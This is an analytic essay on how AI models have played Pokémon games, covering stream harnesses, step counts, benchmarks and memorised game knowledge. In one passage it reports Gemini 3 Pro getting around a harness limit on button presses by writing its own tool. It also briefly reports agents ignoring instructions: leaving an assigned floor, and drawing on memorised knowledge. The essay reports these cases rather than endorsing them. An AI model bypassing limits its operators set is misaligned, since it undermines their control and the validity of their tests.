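In each Victory Road puzzle, the player must push a boulder onto a floor switch to open a barrier. Opus 4.7 could see the switches. According to the most detailed account of the run, by a long-time viewer, the two previous models could not, and Opus 4.7 finished the game because of its better vision. The other evidence of better vision is from earlier in the run, when Opus 4.7 could make out the trees that Cut removes, although it did not always recognise them, and could tell which way the arrows in the Hideout pointed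 after zooming in.

Other viewers dispute the explanation. They remember Opus 4.6 remarking that one square looked different from the rest and suggesting that it might be a switch. More often it took the square for an item, found that it wasn't one, and dismissed it as decoration. It once had a note describing what a switch looks like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. In their view, Opus 4.6 saw well enough but failed at strategy and memory, because it seldom thought to find the switch before pushing.

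Both accounts may be partly right, since a model that sees a switch poorly will also dismiss it more easily. Opus 4.7 saw clearly but still was not good at the puzzles. In one, its notes and stored screenshots both showed that the switch was to the left, yet it took nearly a day to conclude that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

Opus 4.7 was also lucky. The move Dig takes the player out of a cave and, in Victory Road, resets the boulders. Earlier Claude models had a habit of using Dig when they were confused, which destroyed their progress. When Opus 4.7 picked up the item that teaches the move, its party was full and none of its Pokémon could learn it. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag. One viewer doubts that Dig would have ruined the run, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on its solutions and re-solved puzzles several times without much trouble. If so, Dig would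 only have wasted time. Still, no earlier model had resisted using Dig, and a single run can't show how much Opus 4.7 benefited from not having it.

After the cave, Claude beat the Elite Four and the Champion in only a few attempts. It lost a close match to the Champion, then bought healing items and revives and used them to win. Opus 4.5 had rarely prepared for anything beyond its next goal, so buying supplies before a rematch may be better evidence of improvement than Claude's handling of the switches.

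Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game after so much publicity. Nobody produced evidence that it had, and one reply was that a company willing to do so would have done it earlier. Either way, memorised knowledge of the game affected all of these runs.

### What a step counts

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools, one for enlarging a region of the screen and one for saving full or partial screenshots for reference. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without the zoom tool, though the tool looks like a response to that area. The saved screenshots helped in small ways. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it had a blue roof, which Claude associates with shops. When Claude later reached the real shop, it looked back at its screenshot and realized its mistake.

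Claude could also now queue longer sequences of buttons in one step and press A several times in a row in menus and dialogue, which the harness had previously blocked. Victory Road is full of wild Pokémon, and running away from each one takes several presses. Escaping in fewer steps left more of the context window free for the boulder puzzles. The viewer who pointed this out thought it had a bigger effect than the zoom tool, but admitted that the size of the effect was hard to judge.

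The same change makes the step counts less reliable, since a step could now include more button presses. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground. For example, if Opus 4.6 had averaged 1.5 presses per step and Opus 4.7 had averaged three, Opus 4.7 could have covered a stretch in 40% fewer steps while pressing 20% more buttons.

However, Hershey presumably loosened the limit because the newer model could handle it. An older model given the same freedom might have queued up five wrong moves instead of one and ended up slower. By Opus 4.7, Hershey had also weakened the harness by removing the critic that checked Claude's notes, the hints that helped it interpret the picture, and some general advice in the prompt. Some changes to the harness therefore helped the newer models and others hindered them, and the net effect is unknown.

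Even with a fixed harness, step counts would not be fully comparable, because models differ in how many buttons they choose to press per step. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* offers a small comparison from FireRed, in which three models used the same tool, whose description recommended sequences of one to five presses. Claude Fable 5 put several presses into 85% of its calls. Opus 4.8 never used more than three, and a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, pressed a single button 60% of the time, though it occasionally pressed a dozen or more. The tests of Opus 4.8 and Qwen were informal, but they show that the number of presses per step depends partly on the model, so step counts favor models that commit to several moves at once.

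Steps better reflect the cost of running the model, since each one requires another round of reasoning, and they show how many decisions an agent needed. Button presses better reflect skill at the game itself, and a harness could easily log them. The published comparisons for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 use steps.

Even the number of steps in the winning run is uncertain. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post that scores its author's forecasts for the year, gives about 112,000 over several months of play. That is also the number of steps Opus 4.5 spent in Cinnabar Mansion, and it is hard to reconcile with viewers' comments that Opus 4.7 saved many steps, so it may be a mix-up.

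Charts that plot milestones in story order also hide the actual order of events in these runs. When Opus 4.7 got into difficulty, it tended to leave and do something else, so it worked on several dungeons in parallel and spent a lot of time walking between them. It left Rock Tunnel to get Flash, a move that lights up dark caves for human players, but the trip gained it nothing because the harness already marked the squares it could walk on. One viewer plotted the raw step data and found that, more often than in other runs, Opus 4.7 entered a dungeon and completed other tasks before coming out.

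### A small gain that finished the game

The people who followed the stream most closely judged Opus 4.7 smarter than Opus 4.6, but not by a large margin, and did not consider its finish a breakthrough. They thought its run was better in some respects but not all. It quickly abandoned failing approaches and had finally learned to avoid trainers it could see on the screen, but it also mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt and left the building without getting through. Small improvements over several versions had added up to enough to get past the last obstacle.

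If that judgement is right, the milestone chart gives nearly the opposite impression of the last two upgrades. Opus 4.6 got barely further than Opus 4.5, although it took a fraction of the steps to get there. Opus 4.7 got past a cave where Claude had been stuck for months and finished the game, but modestly better vision, some luck and an easier way of pressing A may account for most of that progress.

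The finish is more reliable evidence than any of the step counts because it doesn't depend on the choice of unit, and Opus 4.6 had not finished even after months of additional steps. It shows that one Claude model, in this harness, could complete Red from a new game, which no earlier version had done on the stream.

Hershey told Engadget in 2025 that he would probably keep showing the public how each new model plays. But the series on Red seems to have ended with Opus 4.7, and there is no known public stream of a later Claude. When Fable 5 finished FireRed a month later, in about 50 hours of play according to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic released a time-lapse of less than a minute. Viewers can't tell from it where the model got stuck or for how long.

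## The Gemini runs and the comparison with Claude

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, a year before Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Red on the public stream. The developer of the Gemini harness warned viewers against treating such milestones as evidence that Google was ahead of Anthropic, and the details of the runs mostly support his warning.

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started the stream on 28 March 2025. On its information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he explains that he picked Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was his first Pokémon game. The two versions differ only in a few of the creatures the player can catch. Zhang thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

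Google began publicizing the project within weeks. In April, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, posted a chart of Gemini's progress and added that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness". Google later used the two completed runs as the first showcase of the model's abilities in its paper *Gemini 2.5*. People in the stream's chat claimed that Google had contacted Zhang and perhaps helped with usage limits or credits. By the end of the year he reportedly had free use of Google's models, but not of its competitors'.

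### The lead in April 2025

When Kilpatrick posted his chart, Gemini had got nearly twice as far through the game as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000.

That ratio partly reflects how long Hershey let a stuck model continue. Claude had obtained Flash at about 118,000 actions and had made little progress in the 500 hours since. If Claude's count stops at Flash, Gemini had used 58% as many actions rather than 32%. Gemini's count was slightly low because the stream's counter wasn't running for about the first 48 hours, but it probably missed only about 7,000 actions.

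Gemini was clearly ahead on either count. The two harnesses shared a general design but differed in nearly every part:

| Part | Claude harness, spring 2025 | Gemini harness, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Overlay with a grid of coordinates | Grid with more detailed text labels, on graphics redrawn in the style of the later games |
| Map | None reported | Text map of the areas explored so far |
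| Navigation | Code that walks the hero to a valid square on the screen | A copy of Gemini that plans routes, including to squares off the screen |
| Critic | Checks Claude's notes | Reviews the last 100 actions and suggests what to do next |
| Puzzle help | None reported | A copy of Gemini for boulder puzzles, added for Victory Road |
| Developer's changes | Before the stream began, by Zhang's account | During the run |

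The labels and the map gave Gemini a large advantage, since both models read the Game Boy's screen badly. The navigation tools are harder to compare. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better one, because it worked whenever Claude named a valid square. A commenter on his post disagreed, noting that Claude's tool could not reach beyond the edge of the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around any larger obstacle. Gemini's pathfinder could send the hero halfway across a map. Gemini might need only one or two turns to get through a maze it had already explored, where Claude needed a day, and by then an agent has often forgotten why it went in. But Gemini could not use the pathfinder to enter unexplored squares, so the tool helped most on return trips.

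The pathfinder could plan a route by simulating breadth-first search, a standard method for finding the shortest path. It marks every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the destination, then traces the marks back. A conventional program does this almost instantly and without mistakes, but Gemini had to do it by reasoning in text. Google reports that Gemini found paths of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150, often while working from more than 100,000 tokens of context.

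Zhang added the pathfinder in the middle of the first run. Gemini had so much trouble with the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout that he told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze there. It left the floor anyway. On 14 April he gave it the pathfinder, and it solved the maze. Claude models also kept getting stuck in the Hideout until Opus 4.5, so a good part of Gemini's lead came after it used a new tool to pass this obstacle.

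Google lists these arrow mazes among the puzzles that Gemini could solve in one attempt. The claim is partly fair, because the pathfinder was Gemini and did its own reasoning. But Zhang, rather than Gemini, noticed that Gemini kept failing and that a separate planner might help. Recognising when an approach isn't working is a large part of what an agent has to do on a long task.

Zhang defended his interventions as general improvements and said his only specific hint was that Gemini had to talk to a certain Rocket member twice to get a key. He considered this a bug, and the later Yellow version fixed it. Some of his general advice was still fairly specific. He discouraged Gemini from planning routes between floors after it began to hallucinate them, and the instructions reportedly came to include a reminder to use Surf on long routes that cross water. He considered providing an outside walkthrough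 but decided it would be unfair. The critic wrote its own "Walkthrough" from Gemini's memory of the game, but it was often wrong.

When a Reddit user asked Zhang why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." Bradshaw, who had watched both streams, largely agreed. A friend of his was testing models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in a simpler harness and had found only subtle differences between them. Gemini was better at drawing itself a map, and Claude gave up mistaken objectives sooner. Without a refined harness, though, all the models had trouble leaving the hero's bedroom.

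Another commenter called Bradshaw's argument a straw man. He wrote that nobody at Google had claimed the stream was a rigorous test, and that getting so far with fairly light scaffolding was surely a win for the model. Gemini finished the game about two weeks later, which strengthens his point, because Zhang's harness contained no route through the game and Gemini still had to decide where to go, win the battles and recover from its mistakes. His description of the scaffolding as "fairly light" is harder to defend. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* has "with a little help" in its headline but "significant technical support" in its text, and the second phrase is a much better description of a harness with a map, a critic and two specialised helpers. Gemini's win was a real achievement, but it didn't show whether Claude would have won with the same tools.

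### Two completions of Blue

Gemini completed the game twice in the spring and early summer of 2025. The second run took exactly half as long as the first, but several things had changed between the runs. The hours in the table come from Google, and the action counts from a viewer.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version |
| Harness | Changed as problems arose | Fixed from the start |
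| Help from Zhang | Occasional | None |
| Route to Cinnabar Island | By sea from Pallet Town | Through the Seafoam Islands, a harder detour |
| Hours | 813 | 406.5 |
| Actions | About 106,500 | 36,801 |

The number of actions fell by about 65%, while the hours fell by 50%, so the average action took about 40 seconds in the second run, compared with 27 in the first. Google's chart uses hours, so it makes the improvement look smaller than a count of actions would.

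Neither figure shows how much of the improvement came from the new version of the model. Gemini spent long periods of the first run stuck without tools that Zhang had not yet written. It had all of them from the start of the second run, and that alone might have saved hundreds of hours. To separate the two causes, Zhang would have had to run the March model again in the finished harness. Google doesn't report such a run, and it doesn't credit the new version with the faster time.

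The second run is still better evidence about Gemini than the first because Zhang committed in advance to not intervening unless a limitation of the system left Gemini hopelessly stuck, which might take weeks to establish. He would then improve the harness and start over. Since a failed run would lead to another attempt with better tools, Gemini was likely to finish unaided eventually. It did so on nearly the first attempt. Zhang had started a run on 17 May but abandoned it five days later so that Gemini could begin alongside the new Claude 4 run. Opus 4 still had three badges when its run ended in August.

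### Google's claim about coherence

Google's main conclusion from the two runs is that Gemini showed long-horizon task coherence, the ability to keep working towards a distant goal through many smaller ones. Gemini could change its goals at any time, but it still collected the moves it needed to open up new parts of the map and became Champion despite real and imagined setbacks. *Gemini 2.5* calls this coherence "remarkable".

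The runs support a claim of this kind, but much of the coherence came from outside the model. The game preserves progress, since a player can't lose a badge and locked gates rule out many wrong turns. The critic kept suggesting what to do next, and the harness produced a summary about every 100 actions, or some 370 over the second run. Gemini only had to continue sensibly from a short account of what had happened so far, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than keeping track of 400 hours of play.

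Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens, but Google reports that when the history grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. This makes the summaries look essential, though Google calls the observation anecdotal. If it is right, a large context window is of limited use on a long task, and a model's ability to find a fact in a long text is a poor guide to its ability to plan from one.

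Some of Gemini's play was incoherent. In the second run, it needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. According to the viewer who reported the action counts, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again after its defeats, although it could have flown straight back to the League. A milestone chart can't show this repetition because Gemini had already passed Victory Road.

### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

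Zhang's next comparison dealt with the biggest problem in the earlier ones by having Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro play the same game in the same harness, Gemini Plays Pokémon. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes the live race, which he started the day after he published his first impressions of Gemini 3 Pro. He had developed the harness around 2.5 Pro, so if it favored either model, it was probably the older one.

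Gemini 3 Pro had won all 16 badges and defeated Red, the game's hidden final opponent, by the time Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges. The most detailed figures come from a secondary account, Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro's run took 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens, and projects that 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens to finish. On those figures, the newer model would be about four times as fast and use about an eighth as many tokens.

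The projection is the weak part of this comparison. At a constant rate, four badges in 17 days would become 16 in 68 days, which is very close to the published figure. But an agent can stay in one building for weeks, as Opus 4.5 did in Cinnabar Mansion. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have sped up once it had a strong team, or it might never have finished. The badge count when Gemini 3 Pro won, 16 to four, was observed directly and doesn't depend on an assumed rate.

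Counting days also understates Gemini 3 Pro's advantage. A reader in the Hacker News discussion *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, posted by alphabetting, quotes Zhang's remark that Gemini 3 Pro "was often overloaded", which caused long periods of downtime that 2.5 Pro mostly avoided. Tokens are a better measure because a model uses none while it waits. Another reader multiplied the 1.88 billion tokens by $12 per million, the price of output tokens, and got $22,560 for the run. Input tokens are cheaper, so the real cost was lower if the total includes the text the harness sent to the model.

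Gemini 3 Pro's use of screenshots also helps explain its lead. In the eighth Gym, the player has to push boulders through holes in the floor. The game-state text did not show which boulders had already fallen, and Gemini 3 Pro went in circles until it checked the screenshot and saw that the puzzle was finished. It also read its opponents' health from the screen, since the text did not include it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had played part of Blue about as well without images as with them. The newer model's ability to get useful information from images is a more specific finding than a badge count.

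Gemini 3 Pro lost no battles. It calculated how much damage each attack would do, including the effect of weather, and spent seven hours on the final fight. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned its battles poorly and made up for it by training its team far more than it needed to. Quantum Zeitgeist also lists some familiar faults in Gemini 3 Pro. It assumed that the game's radio used the left and right buttons, when it used up and down, and lost hours without testing the assumption. It also tended to ignore what characters told it about puzzles and to finish one task before starting another, even when it could have advanced both.

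Each model had only one run, so luck could account for some of the gap. Bradshaw estimated in 2025 that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year. The two Blue runs give a rough idea of how much attempts can vary. One took twice as many hours as the other, and that difference includes the effect of a better harness and a newer version of the model. The gap of 16 badges to four is wider than that and is strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was the better player, though the fourfold and eightfold figures are much less certain.

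Another reported completion by Gemini 3 Pro took 173 hours. The whole Crystal race took 17 days, or more than 400 hours, so this figure must refer to a different run or an earlier ending. It would be a large improvement on 2.5 Pro's 406.5 hours if both models played the same game to the same ending. If 173-hour runs became normal, ten consecutive runs would take 72 days, and Bradshaw's rigorous test would be much easier to carry out.

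### When the model builds its own tools

During the race, Gemini 3 Pro tried to rename a Pokémon, which takes many button presses. The harness did not allow complicated sequences of presses, but it did allow the model to define new tools. Gemini 3 Pro got around the restriction by writing a tool called "press_sequence", which sent a batch of presses at once. Hershey later loosened a similar limit for Opus 4.7 by hand.

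The two models began with the same harness but could change it, so they did not necessarily share one throughout. This doesn't make the race unfair, because building a better tool is a skill that matters for agents, and the model deserves credit for its tool in a way that it did not for the 2025 pathfinder. But it does make step counts even harder to compare, and a tester who had set the limit for a reason might not welcome the solution.

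In a 2026 summary of *Continual Harness*, co-author milkkarten presents this shift as the main story of the Gemini runs. Early on, a person edited the harness. Gemini later finished Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, on its hard mode. By the time it played Crystal, it was naming its own strategies and writing out tables to solve puzzles. In milkkarten's view, long tasks of this kind are "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem".

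The Blue runs support the first half of that claim, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get through the Hideout until Zhang gave it the pathfinder. The Crystal race is harder to reconcile with the second half, because Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro started with the same harness and 3 Pro got four times as many badges. Gemini 3 Pro may well have won partly by improving its harness, but 2.5 Pro had the same opportunity and used it less effectively, so who or what writes the harness matters as much as having one.

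### Finishing with less help

Later Gemini runs reportedly finished a game with progressively weaker harnesses, and one of them, in about March 2026, is said to have used a harness comparable with Claude's. If so, Gemini finished on roughly equal terms about two months before Opus 4.7 did. That would be a much better reason to put Google ahead than the 2025 victory, though the gap would be two months rather than a year. But comparable harnesses can still differ, and the 2025 disagreement over the pathfinders shows how hard it is to judge which of two tools helps more.

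A finish with less help is more informative than an extra badge earned with more help. When a newer model gets further with a better harness, an outsider can't tell how much of the progress is due to each change. If it gets just as far with a worse harness, the harness can't explain the improvement, which most likely comes from the model. A race in which both models use the same harness supports a similar conclusion by keeping the help constant, and it also shows what the older model does under the same conditions.

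This reasoning assumes that the removed parts were helping. Taking the images away from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, removed an input but little actual help. Finishing without an aid shows that a later model has improved only if the older model would fail, or at least slow down, without it. The comparison is also less clear when the newer harness adds parts as well as removing them, since a harness that loses its map but gains a better pathfinder may not be weaker overall.

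*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* relies on the same principle when it calls the Claude stream the best test of progress in the underlying models, because projects with other models gave them significantly more help. This was a reasonable view of the 2025 runs, but it doesn't apply to the Crystal race, which compared two models that received the same generous help. The race is better evidence of progress between Gemini models than the Claude stream is of progress between Claude models, because Hershey changed the stream's harness along with the model.

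Neither method removes what a model remembers about the game. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests the effect of this memory by having the same agent play both Pokémon Red and Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game, using Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent model from Google's cheaper line. When asked directly, frontier models could list the steps needed to progress in Red and Crystal almost perfectly, but they could list fewer than 30% of the steps in the fan-made games.

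On the first frame of Red, the agent set itself the goal of triggering the professor's appearance. Within 100 cycles it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, reached Viridian City and entered the shop where the player collects the parcel. In Brown, it wandered through the houses of the first town and talked to people, as a newcomer might, but it never tried to leave. It then got stuck in a loop and did not obtain a Pokémon. A hundred cycles is a short test, and the start of Brown may be less obvious. Still, an agent that understood Pokémon games in general should have tried the edge of town, so much of its early speed in Red probably came from knowing that particular game.

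If Gemini 3 Pro had memorized more of Crystal than 2.5 Pro had, perhaps from people's discussions of earlier runs, then some of its lead in the race came from that knowledge and would not carry over to an unfamiliar task. If both had memorized the game equally well, memorization can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro got so much further. Running the same race on Pokémon Brown would take away most of the benefit of memorization for both models.

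## Same-harness tests, replications and standard benchmarks

An anonymous friend of Bradshaw's tested several companies' models in a simpler harness and described the work in *Research Notes*. Unlike the streams, these tests used nearly the same harness for every model.

### Three models in one harness

The tester had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 play Pokémon Red, starting with a basic harness that Hershey had released for others to build on. As the models got stuck, the tester added a coordinate grid, labels that a model could attach to places, coloured squares marking walkable ground, and a critic.

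The tester gave three models the same harness but adjusted how it presented information to each, because strictly identical inputs would have held some of them back for reasons unrelated to Pokémon. Claude received the game-state text in about seven pieces, but Gemini needed it in one block ahead of the screenshot to pick up the image reliably. o3 often missed tool results, so the tester moved them to a separate message.

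All three had trouble recognising what was on the screen. In the hero's bedroom they usually headed for the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the staircase, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more until they stumbled on the real stairs. Only o3 ever went straight to the stairs, once in several tries. It also remembered the opening of the game well enough to get its first Pokémon about as fast as possible. But o3 persisted in its mistakes. In one run it misjudged the position of the balls that hold the first Pokémon by a couple of squares and searched the wrong part of the professor's lab for hundreds of actions. Claude made similar mistakes but was better at recognising them.

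The tester would not rank Claude above Gemini because of Claude's "cripplingly bad vision", but was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better either. Gemini's progress on the stream might have depended mainly on recognising the trees that Cut removes, which Claude could not do. That advantage came partly from the harness, because Zhang's software read the trees' positions from the game's memory and labelled them.

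The notes support the view that Gemini's lead in April 2025 came largely from its harness, but they are informal. They don't include the number of runs or the milestones each model reached, and the harness kept changing during the tests. Cost also limited the comparison to the opening of the game. Two thousand steps cost about $30, and the tester balked at paying $1,500 for the 50,000 steps that Mt. Moon might take. Two models that do equally badly in the opening could still end up several badges apart. The tester later released the harness with a pathfinder and a helper model for exploring. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* reports that these additions helped somewhat but did not make the models "amazing at Pokémon by any means".

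### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard test meant to replace such comparisons. The test ran in 2025 as a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the playthrough part, an agent plays Pokémon Emerald through 15 milestones, from the hero's home town to victory over Roxanne, the first Gym Leader. The competition ranks agents by the share of milestones they reach, ranks those that reach all 15 by time, and breaks ties by number of actions.

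On the Claude and Gemini streams, the game waited while the model thought. Here it keeps running, so a model loses time if it reasons at length before each step. The agent sees the screen and some facts about its team, such as levels and health, but the organisers withhold the state of puzzles, the items in the bag and the moves each Pokémon knows.

Karten and colleagues describe each system by what it is shown, its tools, its memory, how it checks its own actions, and whether it has been trained for the game. They then vary the model or the harness, one at a time, to separate their effects. To compare models, they ran five in their own harness, which has a pathfinder and separate helpers for battles, puzzles and checking progress. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, although Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone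 but cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 fell between Claude and the Gemini models in both time and cost.

Claude's times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes, a more than threefold difference with the same model, harness and route. This is rare direct evidence of how much luck matters, because the streams usually had one run per model. Some of the luck would average out over a whole game, but one bad choke point can outweigh everything else in a run. So a threefold difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

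Karten and colleagues compared harnesses by testing Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the AI companies' own programming tools. These agents could read the game's state, press buttons and use a pathfinder, but had no memory beyond their context window. They ran on the same models that succeeded in the organisers' harness, yet they made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of what they were doing. Without any harness, models from 2025 completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations.

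Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached all 15 milestones. The table compares some of their times with those of human players and the organisers' own runs.

| Player | Method | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | Small networks trained from a language model's scripts | 40 minutes |
| Average human | | 1 hour 22 minutes |
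| anthonys | Language model in a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash in a harness with a guidebook | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Organisers | Gemini 3 Flash in their harness | 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Organisers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Deepest finished 20 minutes sooner than the organisers' average for Gemini 3 Flash, despite using a model from the previous generation. That difference is uncertain because a contest entry may be a team's best attempt, but a good harness evidently made up for an older model. Part of the help came from the team's guidebook, which recommended Mudkip, a water Pokémon with an advantage over Roxanne's rock team, and included pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. Deepest also used the fewest steps of any finisher, 649 compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but came fifth because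 its steps took about 11.5 seconds each, while Heatz's took about 1.5.

A percentage of milestones also depends on how they are spaced. In *ASH*, the agent reached an average of 11.2 milestones in Pokémon Emerald, compared with 9 for the next best method. These milestones cluster near the start of the game, so the same difference represents more progress when both averages are high.

The competition's other half consisted of battles between agents. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' battle ratings with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.45 in size and the highest was 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 an identical ranking. The researchers concluded that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to the benchmarks, meaning almost unrelated, which is stronger than these correlations suggest. However, two underlying factors that account for 91% of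 the variation in the standard benchmarks account for only 27% of the variation in battle ratings. A model's coding score is therefore a poor guide to how well it battles, and the reverse should hold too. These results don't cover playthroughs, which depend more on navigation and memory.

### From near zero to the first badge

The 2025 benchmark VideoGameBench gave models raw screenshots and a set of buttons while the game ran in real time. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the best models completed 0.48% of its games and between 0 and 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal. These scores were too low to rank the models, but they showed how little any of them could do without the help they had on the streams.

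By October 2026, models could get much further from the screen alone. For *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma and colleagues ran each model at its highest reasoning setting in OpenCode, an open-source programming tool. Opus 5 and two other models won the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, got no further than receiving the Pokédex, the hero's electronic encyclopedia, from the professor.

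The two benchmarks use different games and scales, so their results don't give a rate of improvement. They do show that Karten and colleagues' finding about programming tools applied to the models of its time. The tools with which models lost their way in Emerald in 2025 resemble the one with which three models earned a badge in Blue in 2026. Emerald may have a harder opening, but better models probably explain most of the change.

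### An outside test of the Fable 5 claim

On 13 July 2026, the blogger behind the FireRed replication tested Anthropic's vision-only claim for Fable 5 with a harness of about 800 lines. The code stopped the run if Fable 5 received anything besides a screenshot and its own notes. The blogger used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed because it was the copy at hand. Small Chinese characters are harder to make out on this screen than Latin letters, so at least the reading was harder than in an English version.

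There was one run, without retries:

| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pokédex received | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Pikachu caught in the forest | 1,157 | $40.71 |
| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| Run stopped on Route 3 | 2,000 | $73.50 |

The forest delayed Fable 5 the most. It had beaten the trainers there by turn 679 but took another 702 turns, 39% of the turns to the badge, to reach the next town. Elsewhere it played sensibly. After bumping into a ledge, it worked out that the hero can only jump down, wrote this in its notes and never tried to climb a ledge again. When its strongest Pokémon ran low on moves, it planned a route around the tall grass to avoid more battles.

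The run shows that Fable 5 can play the opening of FireRed from screenshots and notes. The blogger also calls finishing the game "a budget question, not a capability question", but one badge is not enough evidence for that. A model that can beat Brock may still get stuck for months in Victory Road, as Opus 4.6 did.

The projected cost of a full game is also unreliable. The blogger assumes that a person needs 25 hours to finish, notes that 2,000 turns advanced the in-game clock by about 19 minutes, and estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. But 25 hours is about 79 times 19 minutes, which gives roughly 158,000 turns and $5,800. Multiplying the turns and cost of the first badge by eight gives about 14,000 turns and $520. The two methods differ by a factor of 11, and neither accounts for choke points.

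The clock also conflicts with the post's description of a game that ran in real time for 6 hours and 45 minutes and never paused for the model to think. It advanced only 19 minutes, and according to the model's instructions, the game advances only when the model acts. Waiting does little harm in a turn-based game, so the badge counts either way. But the harness may have been more lenient than the post suggests, so its hours can't safely be compared with those of a real-time test.

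### What the model remembered

The blogger had planned to publish a simple success story until reading the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after taking its first Pokémon, Fable 5 predicted its rival's choice and wrote down a plan to go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back in exchange for the Pokédex. The parcel first came up in the game at turn 219, when the shopkeeper handed it over.

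Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model, but this evidence doesn't depend on the reasoning being an accurate account. The item's name could not have come from the screen, which had not shown it yet. The place names also suggest that Fable 5 drew on prior knowledge of the game. The game displayed them in Chinese, but Fable 5 wrote "Viridian" 304 times and "Pewter" 210 times. On Route 3 it recognised a minor trainer by his well-known opening line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he leads with.

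All this happened despite instructions not to rely on memorised knowledge. The blogger argues that no wording could have prevented it, because a model needs some of the same knowledge to recognise a dialogue box or a health bar. Fable 5 did follow the instruction in one way, by treating what it remembered as a guess until it saw confirmation on the screen.

Models remember the order of the story, the names of people and things, and roughly where important items are. People who watched the Claude stream saw later versions recall where dungeon exits and key items were, but saw little sign that the models remembered how to solve individual puzzles. A player who reads in a walkthrough that a boulder belongs on a switch still has to find both on the screen and work out the pushes. Knowing that Silph Co. contains a Card Key doesn't help a model that mistakes the key for a person, as Opus 4.5 did.

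The blogger also ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal in the same harness. In 763 turns and three attempts from the beginning, it never crossed Route 29, the game's first route. It had the right information, that Cherrygrove City was to the west and that ledges are one-way, and it recorded each gap it tried. The blogger concludes that how smoothly the model plays depends on how detailed its memory is, not on how well it sees.

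The Crystal test shows that knowing the plot is not enough, but it doesn't rule out vision as an explanation. Crystal was made for an older console than FireRed and has coarser graphics, and Route 29 may be harder to cross than FireRed's Route 1. *GameBoyWorlds* found that leading models could list the steps for progressing in Crystal almost perfectly, so a poor memory of the story is an unlikely explanation. Fable 5 might have lacked finer details, such as the route's layout, or it might have misread the picture. A run with the walkable squares marked would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

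Newer models may benefit from having memorised more about the game, since every public run produces new discussion for later models to train on. In 2025, Gemini knew that the way out of Cerulean City was past a tree on the east side. Claude did not know this, but later Claude models did. Newer models may also make better use of what they know. In *Research Notes*, Claude, Gemini and o3 all knew that the professor first appears in the grass outside town, but all three still mistook his aide for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to make the story continue. Fable 5 used its memory to plan and the screen to check the plan, which the earlier models rarely did.

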